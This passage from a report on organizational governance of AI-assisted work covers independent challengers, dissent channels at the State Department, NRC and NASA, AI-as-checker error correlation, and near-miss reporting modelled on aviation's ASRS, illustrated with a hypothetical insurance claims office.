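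JPMorgan's experience supports the regulators' view that putting reviewers in a separate unit does not guarantee a rigorous review. Structure still matters because a reviewer's place in the organization affects how much pressure they face.

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

NASA's safety staff had a weaker position than JPMorgan's model reviewers. NASA had created a safety office at its headquarters after Challenger, but the shuttle programme still funded much of the shuttle's safety work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that safety staff also lacked the means to do detailed analyses of their own. Pressure over cost and schedule could therefore influence safety decisions without anyone intending it. When managers met during Columbia's final flight to discuss the foam that had struck its wing, the safety representatives were passive and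 did not pass engineers' concerns on to senior managers.

The Board recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical requirements, and nobody else could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that the shuttle was ready to launch. The programme's managers would therefore no longer have decided whether damage was an anomaly or whether they could fly despite it, as NASA's managers had repeatedly done with the O-rings and the foam. The Board drew partly on the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which separates similar powers.

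In 2005 NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer, in which named engineers held authority over particular systems. In 2006 it replaced this with an arrangement run largely through the engineering and safety organizations at its field centres. The programmes still did not pay the people who held the authority, but the arrangement was less centralized than the body the Board had described. It brought the challengers closer to the engineering work, which probably helped their competence and access to information, but it also put them alongside the people they might have to overrule.

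In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its chief of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials accepted his decision, partly because a crew with a damaged shuttle could shelter on the space station. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, which doesn't prove Griffin right, any more than earlier landings proved the O-rings safe. Independent officials had put their objection on record, and the head of the agency had to take personal responsibility for overruling them. An equivalent rule in the claims office would allow only the chief executive to overrule the challenger, and only in writing.

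### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Many organizations try to get challenge with less effort by asking someone to argue against a proposal. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, pooled laboratory experiments in which people read an expert's recommendation and then made a decision. People who also read a critique of the recommendation, a method known as devil's advocacy, generally made better decisions than those who read only the recommendation. The results were less consistent for dialectical inquiry, in which people also read a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

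*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one person really held a minority view with groups in which the researchers assigned someone to argue for it. The sincere dissenter prompted the rest of the group to come up with more and better solutions than the devil's advocate did, whether or not the group knew what the devil's advocate really believed. Related work by Nemeth and other colleagues suggests why. After hearing a devil's advocate, people tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held, perhaps because they felt they had now considered the other side.

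These results are compatible, since Schwenk compared devil's advocacy with no critique and Nemeth compared it with real disagreement. An assigned critic is probably better than none, but a meeting that ends with ten minutes from the devil's advocate may leave everyone more confident than before. Both sets of experiments were short and put no participant's career at stake, so they are weak evidence of how internal challenge holds up over years.

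A red team, which is a group assigned to attack a plan or a system, should spend most of its time looking for failures it can demonstrate. If it only argues, it has the same problem as a devil's advocate, because colleagues may doubt that it believes its own objections. If it gets an insurer's claims system to refuse a valid flood claim, colleagues can check the failure themselves, and the team's sincerity hardly matters.

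Rotating the role of challenger prevents one person from becoming known as the office pessimist and gives each challenger less time to grow friendly with the people they check, but it also loses expertise. The chief risk officer whom JPMorgan's investment office appointed in early 2012 was still learning the job while the traders built up the positions that caused the losses. A term of a year or two would be more sensible than a new challenger at every meeting. Nemeth's results also support giving the job to someone who already doubts the proposal. Such people often work in the department concerned, so without a dissent channel they would have to object to their own manager.

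### Organizations without specialists

A large bank can employ a team of model validators, but a housing charity that uses AI to sort applications may have no statistician. Bank regulators generally ask less of small institutions. The FDIC text exempted most banks with under $1 billion in assets, and SR 26-2 is aimed at banks thirty times that size. The OCC does not require community banks to validate their models every year, according to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*.

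State regulators may provide some of the missing expertise. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that they supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use when they inspect AI. A small organization outside banking could borrow the questions, although someone would still have to recognize a poor answer.

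Much of the work requires knowledge of the job more than of AI. An experienced claims reviewer can decide a blind sample of claims, or judge whether a seeded error is realistic, without knowing how a language model works. A reviewer who spent one day a week on challenge, reporting to the finance director, could decide about 24 claims from scratch each week, or around 1,100 in a working year. This would be enough to estimate the AI's overall error rate, but not to detect a rare kind of error.

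Two small insurers could also lend each other a reviewer, if privacy rules allowed it. The visiting reviewer would have no stake in the host's backlog. A consultant would bring more expertise but would depend on the client for the next contract, so it would help if the board chose the consultant and received the report directly.

### When the vendor holds the information

Most deployers buy their AI systems, so their challengers cannot examine how the systems work. The Federal Reserve guidance notes that a bank might not get a vendor's code, data or methods, but still calls for the bank to understand the product's design, monitor it and compare its outputs with real outcomes. The FDIC text says that small banks that depend on vendors may not need their own developers, but are still responsible for making sure that a model suits its intended use. The vendor can't judge this alone, because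 it doesn't know the bank's customers as well as the bank does.

A challenger can test a system's outputs without the vendor's secrets. The claims office could keep a fixed set of 300 settled claims and run them through the system before and after every update. A person would review any claim whose decision changed. The office would do better to include several claims of every important type, even the rare ones, than to choose claims at random. If an update caused the system to misread a clause that affects 60 of the office's 10,000 weekly claims, a random set of 300 would have a 16% chance of containing no affected claims.

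This method works only if the office knows when an update happens and can delay it until the test is complete. The organization should ask for both rights before signing the contract. Otherwise the office has formal power to restrict the system, but the vendor decides which version is running. Even with these rights, the office won't learn about failures at the vendor's other customers unless the vendor chooses to disclose them.

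### AI as the challenger

A second AI system may be a cheap way for organizations without specialists to challenge the first system's work. It can check every draft without getting bored, and it has no career to put at risk by objecting. The main doubt is whether it makes the same mistakes as the first system.

Suppose the claims office has a second system check all 10,000 drafts, and this checker caught 80% of seeded errors in tests. The office would expect it to find 160 of the 200 wrong drafts and miss 40. But suppose half of the wrong drafts have a cause that affects both systems, such as an ambiguous policy clause, and the checker catches only 10% of those. It would then find 10 of these 100 errors and 80 of the other 100, and miss 110, almost three times as many as the office expected.

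Language models appear to share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. These models are older than those in use in late 2026, and multiple-choice questions differ from insurance claims. Still, buying the checker from another company may provide less independence than it seems. The AI reviewers in Litvak's test also shared a blind spot for deleted information.

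An AI checker that shares many of the first system's errors could still be better than human review that has drifted, though worse than human review that works. Suppose the checker also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,800 correct drafts, or 196. Together with the 90 errors it finds, that makes 286 flags a week. If a person spent 20 minutes on each flag and judged every one correctly, the work would take 95 hours a week, and 110 wrong decisions would still go out. In month 5, after human review had drifted, the reviewers spent 317 hours a week and let 130 through. In month 1, they spent 667 hours a week and let 60 through.

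The calculation assumes that people keep taking the flags seriously, even though about two thirds would be false alarms. A person who has dismissed ten flags in a row may dismiss the eleventh without opening the file. The office should include this human review in its seeded-error tests. It should also test the checker on real errors that people found in the blind sample, because errors written for a test may not have the causes that mislead both systems. Giving the checker the claim file without the first system's draft may also help, so that it reaches its own decision before anyone compares the two.

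Someone also has to write the checker's instructions and decide how suspicious a draft must look before it is flagged. If the head of claims controls that threshold, they will have a reason to raise it in a busy week, and the number of flags will fall as the JPMorgan risk estimate did. The human challenger should control these settings and keep a dated record of every change and the reason for it.

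## Do dissent channels change decisions?

An independent challenger sees the claims office's figures and a sample of its files, but the 20 reviewers see the work every day. In month 3, one of them might notice that the AI's summaries leave out policy exclusions and conclude that reading only the summary for claims under €500 is a mistake. If the reviewer raised this through a dissent channel, someone would have to answer.

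Other reporting routes don't suit this objection. Whistleblowers report lawbreaking, waste or danger, and the manager has broken no law. Employees file grievances about how their employer treats them, and this reviewer has no such complaint. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, and the reviewer can't yet show that anything has. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its staff manual, reserves the channel for disagreements about policy and refers complaints of lawbreaking or waste to the inspector general.

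Dissenters may also have less legal protection than whistleblowers. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020), in *Stifling Dissent*, compared dissent channels at six US agencies. The federal office that handles whistleblower cases told them it was "untested" whether the law protects someone who uses a dissent channel.

### How three channels work

*The State Department Dissent Channel*, by Berndt and Holzer, traces the channel to the Vietnam War. In 1970 more than 50 diplomats signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia. The press obtained it, and President Nixon demanded that the diplomats be fired. The department kept them on, and in 1971 it gave staff the right to dissent. Under the 1998 rules, any employee who is a US citizen can send a message, and supervisors must forward it even if they disagree. The Secretary of State's policy planning staff pass it to the Secretary and a few other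 senior officials. The planning staff acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, but nobody has to investigate the objection or reconsider the policy.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, set up a more demanding process in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. An employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion against a decision the agency has already made. As Van Schooten and Schwellenbach described it in 2020, a panel of at least three people examined the issue. Members came from outside the chain of command where possible, and the dissenter could suggest one of them. The panel agreed with both sides on a statement of the issues, interviewed staff, and wrote a report. A senior manager then decided. Dissenters could stay anonymous by acting through a colleague.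 Since 2006, staff who worked on a document have been able to object before the decision is final, through a separate non-concurrence process.

NASA created its formal dissent process after the Columbia accident. NASA (2023) defines formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against the agency's interests, and that is important enough for higher management to review. The two sides jointly document the facts they agree on and the reasons for each position. The dissenter can appeal the result level by level, up to the head of the agency. Managers usually hold the decision until the dissent is resolved, and can go ahead sooner only if they accept responsibility for the risk.

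| | State Department | NRC | NASA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may object | Employees who are US citizens | Employees and contractors; for drafts, only staff involved | Employees |
| Who answers | The Secretary's policy planning staff | A senior manager, usually after a panel's report | The lowest manager with authority over the decision |
| Time allowed | Normally 30–60 working days | Since March 2026, a target of 11–21 business days | No fixed limit |
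| Appeal | None | To the top career official, for employees | Up to the Administrator |
| Does the decision wait? | The rules do not require it | Staff can object to a draft before it becomes final | Usually |
| Use | Almost nine messages a year, 1972–2017 | About ten cases a year or fewer | No central record |

### What happened to the objections

Most of the evidence that these channels change decisions comes from individual cases, many told by the people involved. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found few public examples in which a dissent changed a policy or led to its serious reconsideration. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who used the State Department's channel to challenge US political strategy in Iraq, could not recall receiving a formal reply. Policy planning staff told him informally, long afterwards, that his message had merit but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".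 Several other former employees said that replies might simply restate existing policy.

Berndt and Holzer argue that the channel has influence. They say officials have adjusted policies and timetables and begun reviews after receiving messages, and that some dissents affected how leaders thought about a problem years later. Berndt is a historian at the department and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so they have seen more of the record than outsiders, but they also have more reason to defend the channel. Outsiders cannot check their account of recent messages, which are still classified.

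The NRC's record is easier to examine because the agency publishes some case files. In 2019 it rejected an employee's objection about reactor fuel, but it clarified its policies and changed several procedures after the employee appealed. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach report that such changes are not uncommon there. Technical disputes may be easier to settle than disputes over foreign policy, but the NRC also required a panel to reach a view on the objection.

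Even with complete records, the success rate of dissent channels would be hard to interpret. People tend to use these channels after ordinary persuasion has failed, so the cases they file are the hardest to win. A manager who knows that staff could file a dissent may also listen sooner, and the channel's statistics would not include that success.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 a former president of the diplomats' union called the State Department's dissent channel healthier than at any time in his 38-year career, according to Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* (2023). The channel still exists, and department rules revised in January 2026 still exempt internal dissent from the review required for employees' public statements, but the conditions for using the channel have worsened.

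The State Department's 1998 rules forbid supervisors from penalizing employees for dissent messages in performance evaluations. In July 2025, the department added "fidelity" to its promotion criteria, including "zealously executing" policy (The Foreign Service Journal, 2025). A supervisor could now mark a dissenter down for lack of zeal without mentioning the message. The administration has also limited an appeals board's authority to challenge dismissals and other penalties, asserting that the Secretary has the final say (Heckman, 2026, *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members*).

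In 2025, staff of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) used the dissent channel to object to the dismantling of foreign aid. Their message prompted questions from Congress but did not save the agency. One signer told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the message existed. The American Foreign Service Association's *Trust is Gone* (2026), based on 1,061 responses from union members, describes how staff felt pressure to make their reports fit Washington's political views and how unwelcome news went unreported. Members chose whether to respond, so the survey can't show how common these problems are.

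The NRC has kept its process but made it much faster. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency set new targets in March 2026. Differing professional opinions should now take 11 to 21 business days, down from 135, and objections to drafts should take 11 to 15, down from a historical 59. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days.

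A faster answer helps the dissenter too, since one that takes nine months may come after the decision has had its effect. The less comfortable part of the reform is a screening tool that ranks objections by their importance for safety, which determines how much work each one receives. The two sides may disagree about how important the problem is, as they did with the O-rings.

In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the interim administrator a letter of formal dissent about the changes the White House was making at the agency. Flying reported that the administration dismissed their objections. NASA's procedure works by appeal to the next level up, but these employees had already written to the head of the agency, so they had no further appeal inside it.

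### Warnings about automated systems

Two government scandals show what can happen to warnings where no such process applies. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared it with what they had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, and claimed benefits while earning nothing for the other half, would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. The government treated the difference as undeclared income and demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it removed much of the checking that staff had done before.

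The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that warnings dated from the scheme's design. In late 2014, lawyers and policy staff in the Department of Social Services advised that the scheme's method of averaging income did not fit the law. In February 2015, the minister responsible for the proposal was advised in a briefing that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards stated that no change was necessary.

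In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the department that ran the scheme, wrote to the department's head about the false debts she was seeing. From March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in individual cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal or change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so other recipients could not learn from them. In August 2018 a law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful. That department never had the advice finalized, and the government kept averaging until November 2019.

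A channel that only promised Taylor a reply would probably have achieved little, because the department's leaders already had the information. A joint document like NASA's might have helped in 2015. If the statement of facts that went to Cabinet had needed the agreement of the lawyers who objected, officials would have found it harder to leave the objection out. The scheme had not started then, so waiting for an answer would have cost only the expected savings.

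In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, examined one case in which officials had stopped payments to families who used the same childminding agency. In a March 2017 memo, she concluded that the authority had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow her advice, and she told a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 that they had then shut her out of the matter. The public learned of the memo only in October 2020. The memo concerned an investigation by officials, although the authority also used a self-learning model to select benefit applications for checks.

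Palmen's warning reached people who could act on it, but they worked for the organization she criticized. A way to take the warning to the minister or an outside panel would have prevented them from settling the question alone, but it might still not have led to compensation. In August 2017 the national ombudsman published similar criticism and recommended compensation for 232 families, but the government agreed to pay only after an advisory committee reported in November 2019. The inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), led the government to resign in January 2021.

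In February 2026, a strike in the US-Israeli war on Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, which Newsweek summarized in November, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplied the military's AI-enabled targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it is too early to know whether a dissent channel could have made a difference.

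### Why people keep quiet

Many objections never reach a dissent channel. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. They commonly feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship, and many thought speaking up would achieve nothing. Detert and Edmondson's *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) identified unspoken rules that people follow even if they have never suffered for speaking up, such as not going over the boss's head and not raising a problem without solid data.

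The rule about data would keep a claims reviewer in particular from raising concerns, because the office has no measured catch rate to cite. A channel for AI-assisted work should therefore accept a well-described suspicion and have someone else do the measuring.

Employees who are afraid to speak up need a different remedy from those who think it would be futile. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found that people's willingness to speak up depended more on whether they expected to have an effect, while their tendency to hold back depended more on whether they felt safe. A channel that protects its users but never changes anything addresses only the fear.

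In a 2016 NRC survey, every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported some negative consequence, such as exclusion from meetings or lost career opportunities. In 2013, 75% of respondents who had used the NRC's non-concurrence process said it had led to a worse performance rating. The groups were small, the surveys measured what people believed had happened to them, and those who felt mistreated may have been more likely to respond. But Van Schooten and Schwellenbach also cite a 2015 survey of the whole agency in which 20% of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. That fear can deter people from raising concerns whether or not the retaliation was real.

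Written bans on retaliation do little if nobody enforces them. In 1994 the US ambassador to Ireland retaliated against two subordinates who had used the State Department's Dissent Channel to oppose a visa decision. The inspector general confirmed the retaliation, and the Secretary of State reprimanded the ambassador, who kept the job.

### Can a channel absorb dissent?

Some critics suspect that organizations create dissent channels to contain objections rather than to learn from them. The State Department's channel drew this suspicion almost immediately. In November 1971 the New York Times suggested that it was meant to curb leaks, according to an article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation that described the channel as dying 13 years after its creation. One of the officials who set up the channel said he wanted to keep dissent "in the house". The Foreign Service Journal (2011) argued that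 the Nixon administration had misrepresented the channel to the public as a way to give ordinary diplomats more influence.

A dissent channel can absorb dissent in at least two ways. Managers can point to the procedure as proof that they considered an objection, and dissenters can feel that they have done their duty and stop pressing. Thomas Boyatt, who led the State Department's work on Cyprus, used its dissent channel to object to US policy during the 1974 Cyprus crisis. He waited four months for a reply. When Congress demanded his memo, the department cut it up and mixed it with other material. Boyatt chose not to leak the memo because he thought that would turn managers against future dissenters. He later wrote that the decision had haunted him.

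But Robodebt and the Dutch case show that organizations can suppress a warning even without a dissent channel. It is more useful to compare channels that only deliver an objection with channels that make someone decide whether it is right. The NRC's panels have changed procedures, despite their problems. An organization can test its channel by giving an outsider last year's objections and replies and asking whether each reply answered the objection or merely restated the decision. If most replies restate the decision, staff have good reason to stop submitting objections.

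### A channel for the claims office

At the claims office, the reviewer's objection to the €500 limit should go to the independent challenger, with a copy to the manager. The challenger can seed errors among the small claims, as proposed earlier, and record what the evidence shows. The manager then has to respond to it in writing. This rule would give objections the formal standing that Barkett and colleagues recommend at AI developers. If the manager and the challenger disagree, the question goes to the chief executive.

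Whether to suspend the new rule while the objection is open depends on how long the answer takes. Reading only the summary saves the office 200 hours a week but lets 40 more wrong decisions through.

| Time to answer | Hours lost if the office pauses the rule | Extra wrong decisions if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 working days | 600 | 120 |
| 60 working days | 2,400 | 480 |
| 135 working days | 5,400 | 1,080 |

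Few managers would accept a pause of 135 days, so a slow channel will probably have no power to pause anything. They could accept a pause limited to 15 days. It would also do little damage if the objection was wrong, because the office would only go back to reading the files as it did in month 2. Pausing an AI system that the office has relied on for years would be much more disruptive, and managers might require evidence of serious harm first.

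The challenger, not the manager, should decide whether an objection is serious enough for a pause, and only the chief executive should be able to overrule that decision. A reviewer who files ten weak objections would then take up some of the challenger's time but could not delay the office's work.

Protecting the reviewer is harder in an office of 20 people, where everyone may guess who objected. The office could let a colleague file on the reviewer's behalf, as the NRC does. Someone outside the claims department should also compare the reviewer's ratings, assignments and pay with colleagues' for two years after the objection, since retaliation often consists of small decisions that are hard to prove retaliatory one at a time.

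The office should publish a yearly summary of the objections and what happened to each. A low count is ambiguous. The part of the US Food and Drug Administration that reviews drugs has over 5,000 employees, and by 2019 its process for serious scientific disagreements had received two submissions in nine years, neither of which reached a panel. Staff may have resolved their disputes elsewhere or decided not to bother raising them. An anonymous survey on whether staff had a serious objection in the past year, and what they did with it, would help distinguish between these explanations.

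## Can confidential near-miss reporting work for AI-assisted work?

Besides a dissent channel for objecting to decisions, reviewers need a way to report events, such as a wrong refusal that a colleague happened to stop before it reached the customer. The reviewer who approved that refusal has good reason to keep quiet, and if they do, the office learns nothing. US aviation has run a confidential system for near-miss reports for 50 years, and several writers on AI incidents want to copy it.

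### How the aviation system works

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport and hit a mountain. Everyone aboard died. Investigators found that another airline's crew made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

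The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Because the FAA also enforces the rules, it decided that people would report more freely to a third party. It asked NASA, which cannot penalize pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA began accepting reports in April 1976.

Anyone involved in aviation can send NASA a report, which takes about half an hour to write. An identification strip on the form holds the reporter's name and contact details. NASA can use these to ask the reporter questions, then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved. If the report describes a hazard that needs fixing, they alert the organization responsible. NASA also publishes selected reports in an open database and a monthly newsletter.

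The receipt is useful to a pilot if the FAA learns of the mistake from someone else. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) rules out a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent; it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence; the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years; and the pilot sent the report within 10 days.

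NASA refers reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA may not use other reports in enforcement, and it says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

### What 2.3 million reports have achieved

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 aviation reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts from these, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, puts the cost of processing at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 for each of the 126,000 aviation reports expected that year. Airlines forward about 85% of aviation reports from their own reporting systems, so most pilots do not have to report twice.

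NASA credits confidential near-miss reports with contributing to the 1981 rule against distracting activities in the cockpit at critical moments, and to early work on collision-avoidance equipment. The reports also helped change the title "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", which makes it clearer that the second pilot has a job to do. But NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Every US pilot has been able to use the reporting system since 1976, so researchers have no comparison group, and aircraft and training also improved over the same period.

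The system also depends on other organizations to act. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that the system does not monitor or demand corrective action, because taking sides could make people less willing to report. A claims office that copied it would need someone else, such as the independent challenger, to check what managers did about each alert.

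### Why a report count is not an error rate

The number of reports depends on how many errors occur, how many of them people notice, and how many of those they report. Suppose the claims office's reviewers report one in ten of the wrong drafts they catch. In month 1 they catch 140 a week and file 14 reports. By month 5 they catch 70 a week and file 7. Reports have halved, while wrong decisions leaving the office have risen from 60 to 130 a week.

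A manager could easily mistake that fall for progress, and could also mistake a rise in reports for a setback. If the office then ran a campaign that persuaded reviewers to report one in three of the errors they caught, reviewers would file about 23 reports a week, even though the AI and the catch rate had not changed.

Real reporting figures are just as ambiguous. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that reports from ACSF members, mostly charter operators, fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. It lists seasonal effects, safer flying and lower participation as possible reasons. In Pennsylvania, where hospitals must report events that harm or could harm patients, reports rose by 9.5% in 2024, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania's patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*. The head of the state's Patient Safety Authority called the increase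 gratifying and saw healthy reporting as a sign of a culture that takes safety seriously.

An organization should therefore read near-miss reports for the hazards they describe and measure error rates in other ways. The claims office can use its blind sample to estimate the AI's error rate and seeded errors to estimate the catch rate. It should not set a target for raising or lowering the number of reports.

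### Just culture and the tired reviewer

People will not report their own mistakes if they expect punishment, but few organizations would promise never to punish anyone. Just culture is an attempt to resolve this with a rule that separates honest error from recklessness. The best-known version is a decision tree that the psychologist James Reason published in 1997. Its questions are whether the person intended harm, whether they knowingly broke a workable rule, and whether someone else with the same training might have done the same. Reason called the last question the substitution test.

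Suppose an AI drafts a denial of a €3,000 storm claim, citing an exclusion that the customer's policy does not contain. A claims reviewer in the twelfth hour of a shift opens the file, as the rules require for a claim of this size, but skims it and approves the denial. The next morning a colleague who posts the letters notices the mistake and stops the denial.

| Question | Answer here | What would change the outcome |
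| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the reviewer mean to deny a valid claim? | No | Denying it out of dislike for the customer |
| Did the reviewer knowingly break a workable rule? | No, the reviewer opened the file | Recording the file as read without opening it |
| Might a colleague have done the same after twelve hours? | Probably | Evidence that colleagues still catch such errors at that hour |
| Has the reviewer made this mistake repeatedly? | No | A pattern, which would first call for retraining or different work |

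Given these answers, the office should ask why the rota allowed a twelve-hour shift rather than punish the reviewer. It can also test the third answer by planting errors late in the day. If the whole team catches 70% of them in the first eight hours and 35% after the tenth, the reviewer performed much as a colleague would have.

The second question is harder when practice has drifted. If most reviewers record files as read without opening them and only one admits it, punishing that reviewer would teach the others to keep quiet. David Marx, an engineer who brought just culture into US hospitals, put such habits in a middle category called at-risk behaviour, in which the person no longer sees the danger. He recommended coaching the person and removing whatever makes the shortcut attractive. He reserved punishment for people who knew a risk was serious and unjustified and took it anyway.

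The answer should be the same whether the letter was stopped or went out and left a family without a roof for the winter, because the reviewer did the same thing in both cases. The FAA's waiver departs from this principle by excluding accidents, so two pilots who make the same mistake can be treated differently because one was lucky.

### Who draws the line?

In his 2007 book on just culture, Dekker argued that people draw the line between honest error and recklessness after the fact, usually knowing how things turned out, rather than finding it in the act itself. He therefore considered it more important to ask who has the authority to draw the line than to refine its definition.

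In the claims office, the head of claims is the obvious person to judge the tired reviewer, but also approved the rota and could avoid discussing the shift by calling the mistake careless. A panel of the independent challenger, an experienced reviewer from another team and someone from personnel would have less to gain from blaming carelessness. The panel should write its questions before any case arises and decide without knowing how much harm followed.

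EU Regulation 376/2014, which covers civil aviation, protects staff from punishment for actions, omissions and decisions that match their experience and training, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Employers must consult staff representatives before adopting internal rules on just culture. Each member state must name a body to which employees can complain if an employer breaks the protections. Staff therefore have some say in which conduct is protected, although the employer usually decides first and national criminal law can still override the protection.

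The regulation also does more than the US system to make organizations act on reports. Staff must report specified kinds of occurrence within 72 hours and can report others voluntarily. When an airline analyzes reports and finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must give the regulator preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. None of these rules protect someone who reviews insurance claims, but an employer can adopt the same terms in its own policy or in an agreement with a union.

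### Why hospitals have struggled with the same idea

Hospitals report safety events in large numbers. Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, counted 326,672 reports to Pennsylvania's patient safety reporting system in one year. Hospitals filed 32.0 reports per 1,000 patient days, and 96% of all reports concerned events that could have injured a patient but caused no serious harm. Worldwide, 60% of healthcare facilities take part in incident reporting and learning systems, according to *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture*.

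Even so, most errors go unreported. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration's National Patient Safety Program* (2009) cites an estimate that staff report only 10% to 20% of errors, and that 90% to 95% of reported errors harm nobody. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites a figure that over 95% of adverse events in medical records are missing from official reports. The sample is also skewed. An article on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog points out that few doctors file reports. Nurses file most of them, so errors that only doctors see are more likely to stay hidden.

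The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, tried to copy the aviation system. In May 2000 it signed an agreement with NASA to run a confidential Patient Safety Reporting System alongside the hospitals' own reporting. NASA removed names from the reports, as it did for pilots, and Connell notes that federal law strongly protected the reports from use in lawsuits.

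The copy's budget peaked at $3 million a year in 2002 and 2003 and had fallen to $1.4 million by 2008, while the budget of the VA's own patient safety office grew from $3.6 million to $10 million. *VA Patient Safety Program* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes interviews with 81 randomly chosen doctors and nurses at four facilities. Only 51% knew of the NASA system, even after interviewers explained it to those who did not recognize the name. NASA's *Patient Safety Reporting System* page now says the system is "available to collaborate" with hospitals but names none that use it.

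No evaluation explains the decline. One plausible reason is that VA staff could already report to a safety manager in their own building, so a second route added little. Reporting to NASA also protects pilots from a specific penalty, but no equivalent regulator could waive a penalty for a nurse who reported a close call. An AI reporting scheme could have the same problem if it adds a separate form and gives the reviewer nothing in return.

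Local leadership seems to have made more difference. Staff at one of the four VA facilities had rarely reported close calls, but they reported 240 in the six months after leaders declared safety a priority and introduced a simple reward. At another, the quality manager did not know that close-call reporting was compulsory. These figures show that leaders can change how much people report, but not that patients became safer.

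Action on reports was also slow or uncertain, and reporting can become a ritual when nobody uses the reports. GAO describes a nurse who reached for liquid Tylenol and found potassium chloride, which can kill, in a similar container in the same drawer. She reported it, received a cafeteria voucher and later saw a warning poster in the hall, but she wondered whether anyone had told the other hospitals. In 2004 the VA funded a bar-code project after its safety office had found weaknesses in the labelling of blood and laboratory samples. In 2009 the VA Office of Inspector General found that the project had "virtually stopped" after a reorganization of the computing department.

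### What counts as a near miss when correcting the AI is routine?

A pilot who nearly hits a mountain knows that something unusual has happened, but claims reviewers correct 140 AI drafts in an ordinary week. Each correction counts as a near miss by the usual definition, because somebody caught an error before it did harm. If each one required a half-hour report, the reports would take 70 hours a week. Reviewers would soon stop writing them, or would stop correcting small errors to avoid the paperwork.

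The software can log routine corrections without anyone writing a report. People should report cases where the planned check failed, luck played a part, or the possible harm was severe. When deciding whether to report an error, a reviewer can ask whether the next reviewer would have caught it.

| Event | Report it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reviewer corrects a wrong date that contradicts the file | No, the log is enough | The check worked |
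| A colleague stops a wrong denial that a reviewer had approved | Yes | The check failed |
| A reviewer spots a false repair estimate only because they know the garage | Yes | Another reviewer would probably have missed it |
| A draft would have stopped payments for emergency housing | Yes, even if the reviewer caught it at once | The possible harm was severe |
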